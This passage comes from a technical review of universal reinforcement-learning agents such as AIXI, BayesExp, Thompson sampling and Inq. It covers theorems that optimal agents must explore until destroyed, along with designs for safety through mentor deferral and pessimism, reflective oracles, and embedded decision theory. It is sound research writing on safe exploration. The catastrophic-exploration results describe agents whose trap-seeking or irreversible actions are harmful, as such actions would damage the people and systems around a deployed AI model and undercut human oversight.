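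Lattimore and Hutter's agent therefore explores in bursts. It goes through a fixed list of deterministic environments and acts as if it were in the first one that fits its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t random actions, which gives roughly a hundred exploratory steps in the first million. Because the bursts grow without limit, the agent will eventually, by luck, follow the best policy for the true environment for a whole effective horizon during one of them. If the agent is losing much reward by relying on its current model, such a burst reveals the model's error. With geometric discounting, this agent is weakly optimal.

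BayesExp, which Lattimore and Hutter published in 2014, calculates how much information it could expect to gain from exploring, measured as the relative entropy of the new weights to the old ones. If the expected gain exceeds a threshold that falls over time, it follows the most informative policy for a whole phase. Otherwise it acts like an ordinary Bayes-optimal agent. The Bayes-optimal agent that gave the unknown lever a 20 percent chance of being good, with a discount factor of 0.8, never tried it. But a trial has an expected information gain of 0.72 bits, so BayesExp tries the lever once the threshold falls below that. Leike proved that an updated version is weakly asymptotically optimal.

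During its exploration phases, BayesExp behaves like a knowledge-seeking agent. Such an agent learns to predict the results of every policy, including those it does not follow, but it has no reason to use its predictions to earn reward.

#### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed Thompson sampling in 1933 for choosing between treatments of unknown quality. In the version by Leike and colleagues, the agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, then draws again. In the two-lever example, it draws the environment with the good lever one time in five, so on average it first tries that lever on its fifth draw.

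Leike and colleagues prove that this agent is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class that contains the true environment μ. The weight of μ does not tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing μ and keeps testing μ's best policy. It also tests the best policy of any other environment ρ that keeps a substantial weight. In the long run, ρ can therefore keep its weight only if it predicts the results of both policies almost correctly. Then

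best value in μ ≈ value of μ's best policy in ρ ≤ best value in ρ ≈ value of ρ's best policy in μ

so acting on ρ is almost as good as acting on the truth.

The agent isn't strongly optimal, because it commits itself for a whole horizon. Suppose staying at home gives a reward of 0.5 per step, and a two-step detour gives none unless a prize has appeared at the far end. The prize may appear at any later step, so the agent never rules it out and sets off infinitely often. After the first step of the detour, someone who knew there was no prize would turn back, which has a value of 0.45 when γ is 0.9. The agent continues, for a value of at most 0.405. Later papers by Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but the paper they cite proves optimality in mean and leaves open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal.

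Such exploration can greatly reduce the reward the agent itself expects. Leike and colleagues consider n possible environments with n + 1 levers. In each environment, the first lever always gives a reward just below 1, say 0.99, one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. A Bayes-optimal agent that is not too patient keeps pulling the first lever. With n = 1,000, it earns 10 less over the first thousand steps than an agent that knows which lever gives 1. Thompson sampling searches for that lever and earns about 500 less than the informed agent.

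#### Optimism and inquisitiveness

Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent keeps a finite set of hypotheses and follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. It tries the unknown lever at once, however improbable the good hypothesis is, because the value under that hypothesis is 1, which is more than 0.6. The agent drops any hypothesis that turns out to be false and acts on the most favourable one left. This strategy is weakly optimal, but only in more restricted classes of environments.

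In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed Inq (for "inquisitive"), the first agent known to pass the strong test in all computable environments, including random ones. For every length m, Inq finds the m-step expedition with the highest expected information gain. At each step it takes the next action of such an expedition with a probability proportional to that gain, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m + 1)), and otherwise it takes the Bayes-optimal action. It also considers continuing expeditions that it could have begun a few steps earlier.

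Inq never commits itself to finishing an expedition; it decides at each step whether to continue. For a three-step expedition, the probability of continuing is capped at 1/36 per step, so the probability of continuing at all three steps is at most 1/46,656. This avoids the drop in the policy's value that occurs with Thompson sampling every time an expedition begins, though it looks wasteful.

The proof uses the fact that an agent's total expected information gain cannot exceed the entropy of its prior. If Inq's probability of exploring exceeded some positive level infinitely often, it would complete infinitely many informative expeditions and gain infinite information. The probability therefore tends to zero. Because it depends on the gain from the most informative expedition, expeditions of any fixed length eventually yield little new information, and the forecasts become nearly correct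 for every possible course of action. This argument requires finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues ensure by using weights of 2^(−K(1+ε)) instead of 2^(−K). It also requires a bounded horizon, as with geometric discounting. They tentatively suspected that no agent with an unbounded horizon can pass the strong test.

Approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling were tested on square grids where one cell dispensed a reward three times out of four. All three did about equally well on a 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, Thompson sampling fell behind because it often sampled an environment with the dispenser more than six moves away. It could plan only six moves ahead, so it then moved at random.

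| Agent | How it explores | Asymptotic guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Only if expected reward justifies it | None of the three | – |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Random bursts that grow longer and rarer | Weak | Deterministic environments, geometric discounting |
| BayesExp | Phases that maximise information gain | Weak | Prior with finite entropy, horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age |
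| Thompson sampling | Acts on a randomly drawn environment | In mean | Countable class |
| Optimistic agent | Acts on the most favourable hypothesis | Weak | Restricted classes of environments |
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Always | Correct forecasts for all policies, nothing about reward | Class contains the true environment |
| Inq | Single steps of informative expeditions | Strong | Prior with finite entropy, bounded horizon |

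### What a trapped agent can still satisfy

An agent that opens the door to hell has zero shortfall from the next step on, because even the best policy could do no better from there. The same is true of an agent that destroys itself at its first step. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this weakness and consider it unavoidable for learning in environments with traps.

The guarantees are worth more if mistakes can be undone. Leike and colleagues call an environment recoverable if an agent that behaves as badly as possible for t steps and then switches to the best policy loses a share of its value that tends to zero as t grows. If an agent is optimal in mean in such an environment, its average undiscounted loss per step, counted from the first step, tends to zero. The discount weights must be positive and decreasing, with a horizon that grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting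 qualifies, but because its horizon never grows, the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery. Weights of e^(−√t)/√t fit better, since their horizon grows with the square root of t.

If an environment isn't recoverable, an agent may have to act recklessly to be asymptotically optimal. Leike and colleagues point out that such an agent has to explore every trap, in case it hides a large reward.

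Cohen and colleagues made this into a theorem in the 2020 paper. They assume that the true environment has no heaven, meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal rewards forever. Under this assumption, with probability one, every event either happens to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if there are always more recognisable occasions to come when following some fixed computable policy for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least a certain probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either eventually destroyed or reaches a point where it could not destroy itself if it tried. For an advanced agent in the real world, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because it implies a huge loss of ability.

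To prove the theorem, suppose that the agent tries some course of action on such occasions only seven times. Consider an environment that is identical to the true one except that the eighth try leads to a reward of 1 forever. This environment is computable, and it fits the agent's history just as well. In it, the agent could achieve a value of 1 on every later occasion, but it never makes the eighth try. Its actual value stays below 1 by a fixed margin because the true environment has no heaven, so the agent isn't strongly optimal. A strongly optimal agent must therefore try every course of action infinitely often. If each try is fatal with a probability of at least one percent, the chance of surviving a thousand tries is at most about 0.00004, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

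The same holds for weakly optimal agents, for events that are accessible at a fixed share of all steps. The theorem's conclusion applies to BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq even without the assumption about heaven.

The theorem does not specify when an agent will be incapacitated, and one whose exploration fades quickly may outlive any period its designer cares about. Incapacitation also seems too harsh a word for some cases it covers, such as a robot whose owner has fenced off every cliff. But the proof shows that the danger comes from the optimality test itself rather than from a clumsy algorithm. An agent that must do well in all computable environments can never dismiss the one in which the eighth try leads to heaven. That environment reverses the dogmatic prior by rewarding deviation instead of punishing it. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great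 enough height would enable him to fly, but he never tested it and accepted that he might be missing something.

In this light, AIXI's tendency to stop exploring looks reasonable. The risk of irreversible mistakes also complicates the standard advice on bad priors. Leike and Hutter suggest adding an exploration component to AIXI, and Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling for the same purpose. But if a dogmatic prior says that deviating from a certain policy leads to hell, such an agent will deviate to test this, even in environments where it is true.

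### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose the weaker goal of doing at least as well as a mentor, which may be a human or a trusted existing system. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. It lets the mentor choose the next action with a probability that rises with the expected information gain from watching the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the action that is best under its current beliefs.

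If the horizon is bounded and the class of policies Mentee considers includes the mentor's, then in the limit Mentee's value is at least that of the mentor's policy, and the probability of deferring to the mentor tends to zero. Always deferring would trivially match the mentor's value, but it would use up the mentor's time and prevent Mentee from ever surpassing the mentor.

Cohen and colleagues tested the agents on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that fell into one lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than BayesExp, Inq, Thompson sampling and the mentor itself, and it deferred to the mentor at about 7 percent of steps. The other agents explored until they fell into traps. The mentor had exactly the knowledge they lacked, so the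 experiment mainly confirms that Mentee can learn this from the mentor's wandering and use it better than the mentor does.

Cohen and colleagues prefer that the mentor choose the actions rather than only veto dangerous ones, even though vetoing would interfere less. People may avoid a complicated and dangerous sequence of actions only because they never think of it, and they may still fail to recognise it when a machine begins it.

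Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that a mentor can even restore a finite bound on the total loss in a simpler setting, with finitely many states that the agent can fully observe. The mentor must always have some chance of picking the best action, and the agent takes only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. In a general environment the same state may never recur, so this method doesn't carry over.

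Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor's actions, but its other actions need not be. It may generalise badly and take a disastrous action that it wrongly expects to be rewarding.

### Planning for the worst plausible case

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses that risk with an agent that reverses the optimist's rule. The agent selects hypotheses in order of current weight, highest first, until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across the selected hypotheses.

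In the two-lever example with a discount factor of 0.8, suppose the agent is now 90 percent sure that the unknown lever is good. A Bayes-optimal agent would pull it. With β at 0.95, the pessimist has to include the bad hypothesis, under which a trial is worth 0.8 · 0.6 = 0.48, so it stays with the safe lever at 0.6. On its own it would never switch, so it too has a mentor. At each step, the pessimist draws one environment and one model of the mentor from its current weights and calculates how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every action has a worst-case value of zero. As with Mentee, the pessimist's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks less and less often.

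The main safety result is that, with high probability, the agent never causes an event that has never happened before, although the mentor may. Nobody has to define the event or tell the agent that it is bad. The agent's hypotheses include one that matches the true environment until the event happens and then gives a reward of zero forever. Until the event happens, no evidence can favor the true environment over this hypothesis. If β is close enough to one, the agent always includes the hypothesis in its planning, so causing the event always has a worst-case value of zero. The same kind of hypothesis made the dogmatic prior harmful, but here such hypotheses guard against all unprecedented events at once, and the agent can defer to the mentor, an option AIXI lacked.

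The theorem requires extreme pessimism. It bounds the probability of failure by (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the hypothesis about the event. Suppose the true environment takes 500 bits to describe and the event another 20. To keep the probability of failure below one percent, β needs about 158 nines after the decimal point. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, so that the true environment has a large weight when the agent takes over. If that weight gets close to one, β needs only about eight nines. More mentoring cannot lower this number, because the 20 bits for the event remain.

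The agent treats welcome novelties like catastrophes, so the mentor has to be the first to try a new treatment. Even with a large β, however, the agent does not become a copy of its mentor. Suppose heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that, for any β, the agent will choose heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer who suspects a bias will eventually be 99 percent certain of it, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. When β is close to one, the safety theorem therefore implies that the mentor usually makes the choice that finally convinces the observer. An event that builds up over many actions can thus result mostly from the agent's choices, with the mentor taking only the last step.

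## Environments that contain the agent or others like it

The convergence theorems for prediction, exploration and learning from a mentor all assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. For AIXI, this assumption fails when the environment contains a second AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and no program can approximate AIXI's own choice of action in this way. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, an environment containing a rival AIXI therefore lies outside the class, and AIXI's forecasts about the rival need not converge. Stronger hypotheses alone do not solve the problem, because an agent that responds optimally to a whole class of environments usually has to be more powerful than any of them.

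AIXI also treats its own computation as something the world cannot alter. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is simulating them. The AIXI formula takes a maximum over actions at every future step, so the agent always assumes it will be able to choose well later. Suppose a robot can earn a reward by running its processor so hot that its later actions become random. AIXI can represent this only indirectly, as an environment that overrides its choices from then on. It would have to learn from experience that the processor in its camera image is connected to those choices, and the robot may not survive the first such experience.

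### A grain of truth

In matching pennies, two players show heads or tails at the same time. The matcher gets a reward of 1 if the coins match, and the mismatcher gets 1 if they differ. Suppose the game repeats forever and both players care only about the current round. Each keeps a weighted list of strategies that the other might be using, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and shows whichever side is more likely to win.

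If both strategies are deterministic and each is on the other player's list, dominance makes both players' forecasts converge to the actual moves. The matcher and the mismatcher would then both win every round from some point on, which is impossible. So at least one strategy must be missing from the other player's list.

A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they give positive weight to what the other players actually do. The grain-of-truth problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993, is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who consider every strategy in it.

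In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a small example in which two players repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The class contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the class contains a best reply. This is no longer true if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. After both players have defected, a patient player who expects tit-for-tat does best to cooperate once and restore cooperation, but no strategy in the class does this.

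Adding the missing reply to the class starts a loop. The other player then has a new strategy to consider, so their best reply changes and may itself fall outside the class. Adding that reply changes the original player's beliefs, and so on. Including every possible strategy does not work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give them all positive weight. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare the regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride* in which a man tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by guessing what the poisoner expects him to think.

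### Reflective oracles

In computer science, an oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions which programs may be unable to answer themselves. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles, which answer questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. Given a program that can flip coins, an input, and a number p, the oracle must say yes if the probability that the program prints 1 on this input is above p, and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

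Without this exception, the answers could not be consistent. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 exceeds 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answers yes, the program never prints 1, so the answer should have been no. If the oracle always answers no, the program always prints 1, so the answer should have been yes.

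Now suppose the oracle answers yes with probability q, so the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were 0.4, the program would print 1 with probability 0.6, which is above 1/2, so the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Only q = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case in which the oracle may answer at random. If the program asks about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the oracle has to answer yes with probability 0.7. The program can estimate q by repeating its question a thousand times, but it can never determine q exactly, so it cannot use the random answers to build a new contradiction.

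The oracle also handles programs that may run forever. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.2, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer yes for every p below 0.2 and no for every p above 0.5. Either answer is allowed in between, but the version that Wyeth and colleagues use switches from yes to no at a single cut-off, such as 0.35. Another program can find this cut-off to any accuracy by querying the oracle at 1/2, then 1/4, then 3/8 and so on, and can use it as the probability of a 1. Every program therefore defines an ordinary probability measure, with no probability lost to running forever.

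Leike and colleagues build a class of all environments that programs with access to one fixed reflective oracle define in this way. The class includes every computable environment. It also includes a mixture that dominates the whole class, because a program with the oracle can compute such a mixture.

The agent's choice of action has to belong to the class too. An ordinary program may never find out whether two actions have equal values or merely very close ones, but with the oracle the comparison takes a single question. Let V(a) and V(b) be the best attainable values after actions a and b. Build a program that prints 1 with probability

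(V(a) − V(b) + 1)/2

and ask whether this probability exceeds 1/2. For the device with two buttons, B had a value of 0.54 and A had 0.5, so with B as action a the program prints 1 with probability 0.52, and the answer is always yes. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer either way, but then both actions are optimal. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore follow a policy that programs with the oracle can compute, and the class includes environments that contain such agents.

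Some reflective oracles are limit-computable. Leike and colleagues prove this with a search through tables of provisional answers. At stage k, a table covers the first k questions and gives each answer as a probability rounded to a multiple of 2^(−k). Running the programs in those questions for k steps shows whether the table already contradicts itself. If it does not, the search refines the table and adds another question. If no refinement survives, the search goes back a stage. Each stage has finitely many tables, and at least one series of refinements never fails, so every answer eventually settles. As with any limit-computable quantity, no one can tell when an answer has settled.

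### Reaching an equilibrium in a known game

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. If the players already know one another's strategies, every computable game has a Nash equilibrium whose strategies all belong to the reflective class.

Kalai and Lehrer studied players who have to learn about one another in a repeated game, where all players know their own payoffs and see everyone's moves. They proved that if the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth and all players reply optimally to their beliefs, the game eventually looks like an ε-Nash equilibrium, for any ε above zero. Leike and colleagues stated that their class meets the theorem's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues proved this, and added that the players need not know that the others are Bayesian.

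The grain of truth ensures that the players' forecasts of actual play converge. The players may still be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes, and these beliefs affect which moves seem best. Even with such errors, any pattern of play in this setting that is sustained by optimal replies and uncontradicted beliefs is also produced by some Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies with a discount factor close to 0, the theorem implies that both players end up choosing at random, showing heads about half the time. This is surprising because a player who maximises expected reward never needs to randomise, and can do so without losing expected reward only when heads and tails seem exactly equally good. Such ties can occur in the reflective class because the oracle determines how to complete programs that get stuck. These programs have some weight in every player's mixture,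 so the oracle can shift the forecasts enough to make the values of heads and tails equal.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued in 2001 that players cannot converge in this way. If someone adds a small random real number to every payoff, exact ties have probability zero, so the players do not randomise, and they must fail either to predict each other or to exploit a predictable opponent. Wyeth and colleagues reply that the payoffs in their games are computable, which a random real number almost never is. The reply is sound, since anyone who can write down a game uses computable payoffs, but it shows that the result is delicate, because it depends on exact ties that learning alone would not produce.

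John Nachbar's impossibility theorems assume, among other things, that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the random strategy takes with at least some minimum probability. The reflective class violates this assumption. One of its strategies queries the oracle at each step t for the action that the t-th program favours, and takes the other one. Every deterministic strategy in the class comes from one of these programs, so at some step it takes an action that this strategy never takes.

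All players must use the same oracle. If they settled ties with different oracles, one player's strategy could again fall outside another's hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this assumption for separate agents, though they speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

### When the players do not know the game

Knowing the game matters because an agent that doesn't know it can have a dogmatic prior, under which it fears eternal punishment for leaving its routine. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two such agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules or even that there is another player. The matcher keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds.

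Suppose each player gives weight 0.909 to the hypothesis that any deviation from this routine leads to a reward of 0 forever. As in the earlier calculation, deviating then seems worth at most 0.091. Reasonably patient players expect more than that from their routines, so they continue them forever. Their beliefs contain a grain of truth, and their forecasts become perfect. But the mismatcher could win every round by showing tails, tails, heads, so the two are far from an equilibrium. A mismatcher who knew the rules could not hold this belief, because tossing a fair coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent.

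Agents that explore enough escape this situation. If every player's policy is asymptotically optimal in mean over the reflective class, then for any ε > 0 the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response tends to one. Thompson sampling meets this condition. The result holds for any computable game, including a single endless game without repeated rounds, and the players don't need to know at the start that the others exist.

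A Thompson sampler's prior weights must sum to exactly one, because it draws an environment at random and would otherwise sometimes draw nothing. The usual weights of 2^(−K) sum to less than one, and Wyeth and colleagues did not find a way for the oracle to make up the difference. Other weights work, such as 1/(i(i + 1)) for the i-th program.

The resulting equilibrium is also weaker than the one among players who know each other's strategies. Players cannot learn parts of the game they never see, so they may respond badly in situations that do not arise. Because the test measures a best reply only from the current history onwards, a player who fell into a trap while exploring passes it easily.

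*A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that a group of its agents, which predict returns and act at random with a small fixed probability instead of using Thompson sampling, also converges to an ε-Nash equilibrium. These agents need a different kind of grain of truth, in that their hypotheses must include the true distribution of their future returns. That distribution depends on an agent's own behaviour, and therefore on its own predictions, so the agent faces the problem of self-reference even when it is alone in its environment. A reflective oracle also solves this problem, as long as the agent may break ties at random.

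### One mixture for actions and percepts

To learn about itself, an agent needs hypotheses that cover its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to provide them. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's original mixture to the whole record of actions and percepts, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under its forecasts. Each hypothesis λ now describes a complete history, and its weight changes twice in every step. Writing ρ for the mixture, the changes are:

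- after the action a: multiply the weight by λ(a | h)/ρ(a | h)
- after the percept e: multiply the weight by λ(e | h, a)/ρ(e | h, a)

A hypothesis therefore loses weight for predicting the agent's actions badly, even if it predicts every percept correctly. This is why joint AIXI can fail in the environment that returns the last action, 0 or 1, as the reward. Under the correct hypothesis, the actions are coin flips and each reward copies the action. This hypothesis predicts the rewards perfectly, but over 100 steps it assigns the actions a probability of only 2^(−100). A program that prints exactly those actions and rewards and then stops may be much shorter than 100 bits, in which case it outweighs the correct hypothesis.

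By the theorem on selected bits, some action sequences make the mixture's forecasts fail repeatedly here, and normalising the forecasts fixes this in deterministic environments. Both results concern actions that an adversary might have picked. Wyeth and Hutter assume this worst case because joint AIXI's choices lie outside its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to prove anything useful about them. The negative results about the agent therefore rest partly on an assumption. With a reflective oracle, the agent's policy belongs to the hypothesis class, so there is no longer a reason to treat its actions as adversarial.

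### Is the agent's own action evidence?

Joint AIXI changes the weights of its hypotheses about the world as soon as it acts. This agrees with evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news to receive. Causal decision theory considers only what the action brings about, so a causal agent changes the weights only after receiving the percept. For the two-button device, the evidential calculation favoured the wrong button, because pressing a button doesn't rewire the device.

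An evidential agent does better than a causal one in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself, with the payoffs given above. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating brings 2p on average and defecting brings 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defecting is better by 1 for every p, so a causal agent defects. Its copy does too, and each gets 1. An evidential agent takes into account that its copy will make the same choice, so it compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

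The agent may also be unsure whether it faces a copy. Suppose it assigns probability q to facing a copy, and otherwise expects an opponent who cooperates with probability 1/2, independently of the agent's choice. For an evidential agent, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q and defecting has an expected payoff of q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q, so it cooperates if q is above 1/2.

The device and the twin are formally alike because in both cases the prior links the agent's action to facts about the environment that the action does not cause. A causal agent ignores this link, so it acts correctly with the device but scores one point less against the twin. An evidential agent relies on the link and gets the opposite results. How well evidential reasoning works therefore depends on whether the prior contains the right links.

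An agent's actions also give it less evidence as it learns to predict them. If the mixture gives an action a probability of 0.99, taking it can raise the weight of any hypothesis by about one percent at most, whereas taking an action with a predicted probability of 0.001 can raise a weight a thousandfold. So what the agent expects from an action it almost never takes depends on the few hypotheses that predict it will take that action, and these have had little testing. If the mixture gave an action a probability of zero, the agent could not evaluate it. Meulemans and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every possible history to have a positive probability.

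They give two reasons for making their agents evidential. Evidential agents can cooperate in ways that causal agents cannot, and the approach fits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. This fit with current models is a good reason to study evidential agents, but not a reason to think they choose well.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a mixture that lies between causal and evidential decision theory. It keeps only the rule for percepts from each joint hypothesis and updates the weights on percepts alone. For any actions, it gives the percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture gives them, and at least a fixed fraction of the probability that joint AIXI gives them. It therefore learns the copying environment. As in causal decision theory, its weights do not respond to the agent's actions. But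 a hypothesis's rule for percepts may tie a twin's move to the agent's action, so the mixture seems to give some weight to evidential reasoning as well.

### Predicting oneself instead of planning

In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, an agent with two mixtures, one over environments and one over the policies it might be following. At each step, it estimates how well each action would turn out if it then behaved as the policy mixture predicts, and takes the action with the highest estimate. It therefore maximizes only over the current action, whereas the AIXI formula also maximizes over future ones.

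The estimate can be wrong if the self-model is. Return to the safe lever that pays 0.6 and the unknown lever that always pays 1 or always 0, with equal chances and a discount factor of 0.8. A planner values a trial of the unknown lever at 0.74. Suppose Self-AIXI gives a probability of s to staying with that lever if it turns out to be good, and otherwise expects to go back to the safe lever for ever. A trial is then worth

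0.2 · 0.5 + 0.8 · (0.6 + 0.2s) = 0.58 + 0.16s

which is more than 0.6 only if s is above 1/8. An agent that doubts it would use the discovery has no reason to look for it.

Once the agent has found a good lever, its self-model can improve. Pulling the lever again yields 1 now instead of 0.6, so the agent pulls it again if it expects to behave the same way afterwards in either case. The self-model learns from this, s rises, and the estimates approach those of a planner. More generally, Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that plan k steps ahead and use a self-model for the time after that. Once the self-model has learned to predict this planning, using it after another k steps of planning amounts to planning 2k steps ahead, and so on. Under further assumptions, they prove that the agent converges to one that plans without limit.

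Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but they assumed that its policy is among those its self-model considers. Wyeth and colleagues use one reflective oracle for policies and environments to construct classes for which this assumption holds. The original proof also assumed that the agent's forecasts are sensible for actions it does not take, which can fail, as in the example with the levers. *A Model-Free Universal AI* removes this second assumption by having Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability. The agent's shortfall then eventually stays below a small bound that depends on this probability. In an environment with traps, this agent runs the same risk as any other agent that never stops exploring.

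### Beliefs about whole universes

Self-AIXI has one mixture for its beliefs about itself, which only its actions update, and another for its beliefs about the environment, which only its percepts update. In embedded universal predictive intelligence, the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, agents have a single mixture over "universes". Each universe is a joint rule for the agent's actions and percepts, as in joint AIXI, but the class now includes universes that contain the agent itself, which gives its beliefs a grain of truth. One construction uses reflective oracles. Another uses the reflective universal inductor, a new kind of universal predictor that the programs in its own class can consult.

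If the prior treats the agent's policy and its environment as independent, an embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian one. All differences come from links between the two, which Meulemans and colleagues measure by

S = log₂ [ w(λ) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where the universe λ consists of the policy π and the environment ν.

Suppose the agent's program takes 100 bits, the rules of a game take 50, and the opponent is a copy of the agent. Separate descriptions take 100 bits for the agent and 150 for the environment, which includes the copy. A joint description can replace the second copy of the program with an instruction to reuse the first. If that instruction takes 5 bits, the total is 155 bits instead of 250, so S is 95. Universes that contain similar agents are therefore simpler, and Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior over universes always links policies with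 environments to some extent. An agent with such a prior expects similar agents to behave similarly, without a separate assumption that they will.

In the example, the upper bound on the total log loss also drops from 250 bits to 155. But these are only bounds, and Meulemans and colleagues note that a strongly linked prior can make the same forecasts as its unlinked counterpart. They do prove that the linked prior predicts at least as well on average over universes drawn from that prior. This is reassuring but not very informative, since every Bayesian mixture predicts best on average over universes drawn from its own prior.

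Embedded agents require a different notion of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others, and observes nothing that contradicts them. In repeated games, embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. Unlike a Nash equilibrium, a subjective embedded equilibrium can include cooperation between twins in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

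Cooperation can also rest on a mistaken belief. An agent that always cooperates never sees how its partner would have responded to defection, so it can believe forever that the partner would have defected too. If the partner in fact cooperates unconditionally, the agent gives up a point in every round. Like a dogmatic agent that never leaves its routine, it never sees the evidence that would correct its belief. Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter embedded equilibrium, based on the actual similarities between the agents, but agents converge to it only under additional conditions.

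### Doing without a grain of truth

Reflective oracles enlarge the class of hypotheses until it contains the agents. The alternative is to look for guarantees that hold even if the true environment is outside the class. AIXI already has one, because dominance ensures that its total log loss exceeds that of any environment in its class by at most a constant, whatever produces the percepts, even a rival AIXI. However, every environment in the class may predict the rival badly. The guarantee also covers only the actions that AIXI actually takes, so it does not show that AIXI will respond well to the rival or that play will reach an equilibrium.

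In infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy and colleagues, each hypothesis is a credal set, the same tool used earlier to treat missing probability as ignorance. The agent judges a policy by its lowest value across the environments in the set. The set only has to include the true environment, so a hypothesis can describe one part of the world and leave the rest open.

Suppose the mismatcher in matching pennies shows heads in every even round, and in odd rounds follows a rule too complex for any of the matcher's programs. The hypothesis "heads in even rounds, anything in odd rounds" is still true and can be written in few bits. A matcher who relies on it shows heads in even rounds and tosses a coin in odd ones. This wins three quarters of the rounds on average, whatever the mismatcher does in the odd rounds.

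The agent gives up some reward for this security when the open part of the world is less hostile than it could be. If the mismatcher shows heads in 70 percent of the odd rounds, always showing heads would win 85 percent of all rounds, but an agent with only this hypothesis would still toss its coin. More detailed hypotheses can narrow the gap, but where the agent has none, the guarantee covers only the worst case. If a hypothesis leaves so much open that every policy might end in a trap, all policies have the same worst-case value and the hypothesis provides no basis for choosing among them. The designer also has to choose which sets to include, just as a Bayesian has to choose environments and their weights.

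Neither guarantee helps an agent whose own program may change. Reflective versions of AIXI have unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter consider it an open question how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring addressed changes to an agent's program in 2012. In their most extreme model, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that runs the universe. The machine can overwrite these bits like any others, so the model represents the overheated processor directly. But it assumes so little about the agent that Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence.

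## Computing and approximating the ideal

Nearly all of the agents described so far need unlimited computing power. The universal mixture sums over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing another symbol, and AIXI then uses that sum to plan over all possible futures. *From AGI to ASI* calls the fact that AIXI is not computable "the big crux".

Incomputable quantities differ in how closely a program can approximate them. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) classifies the versions of Solomonoff's mixture on this basis and treats limit-computability as the minimum requirement for a useful ideal.

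### How far each part is from computable

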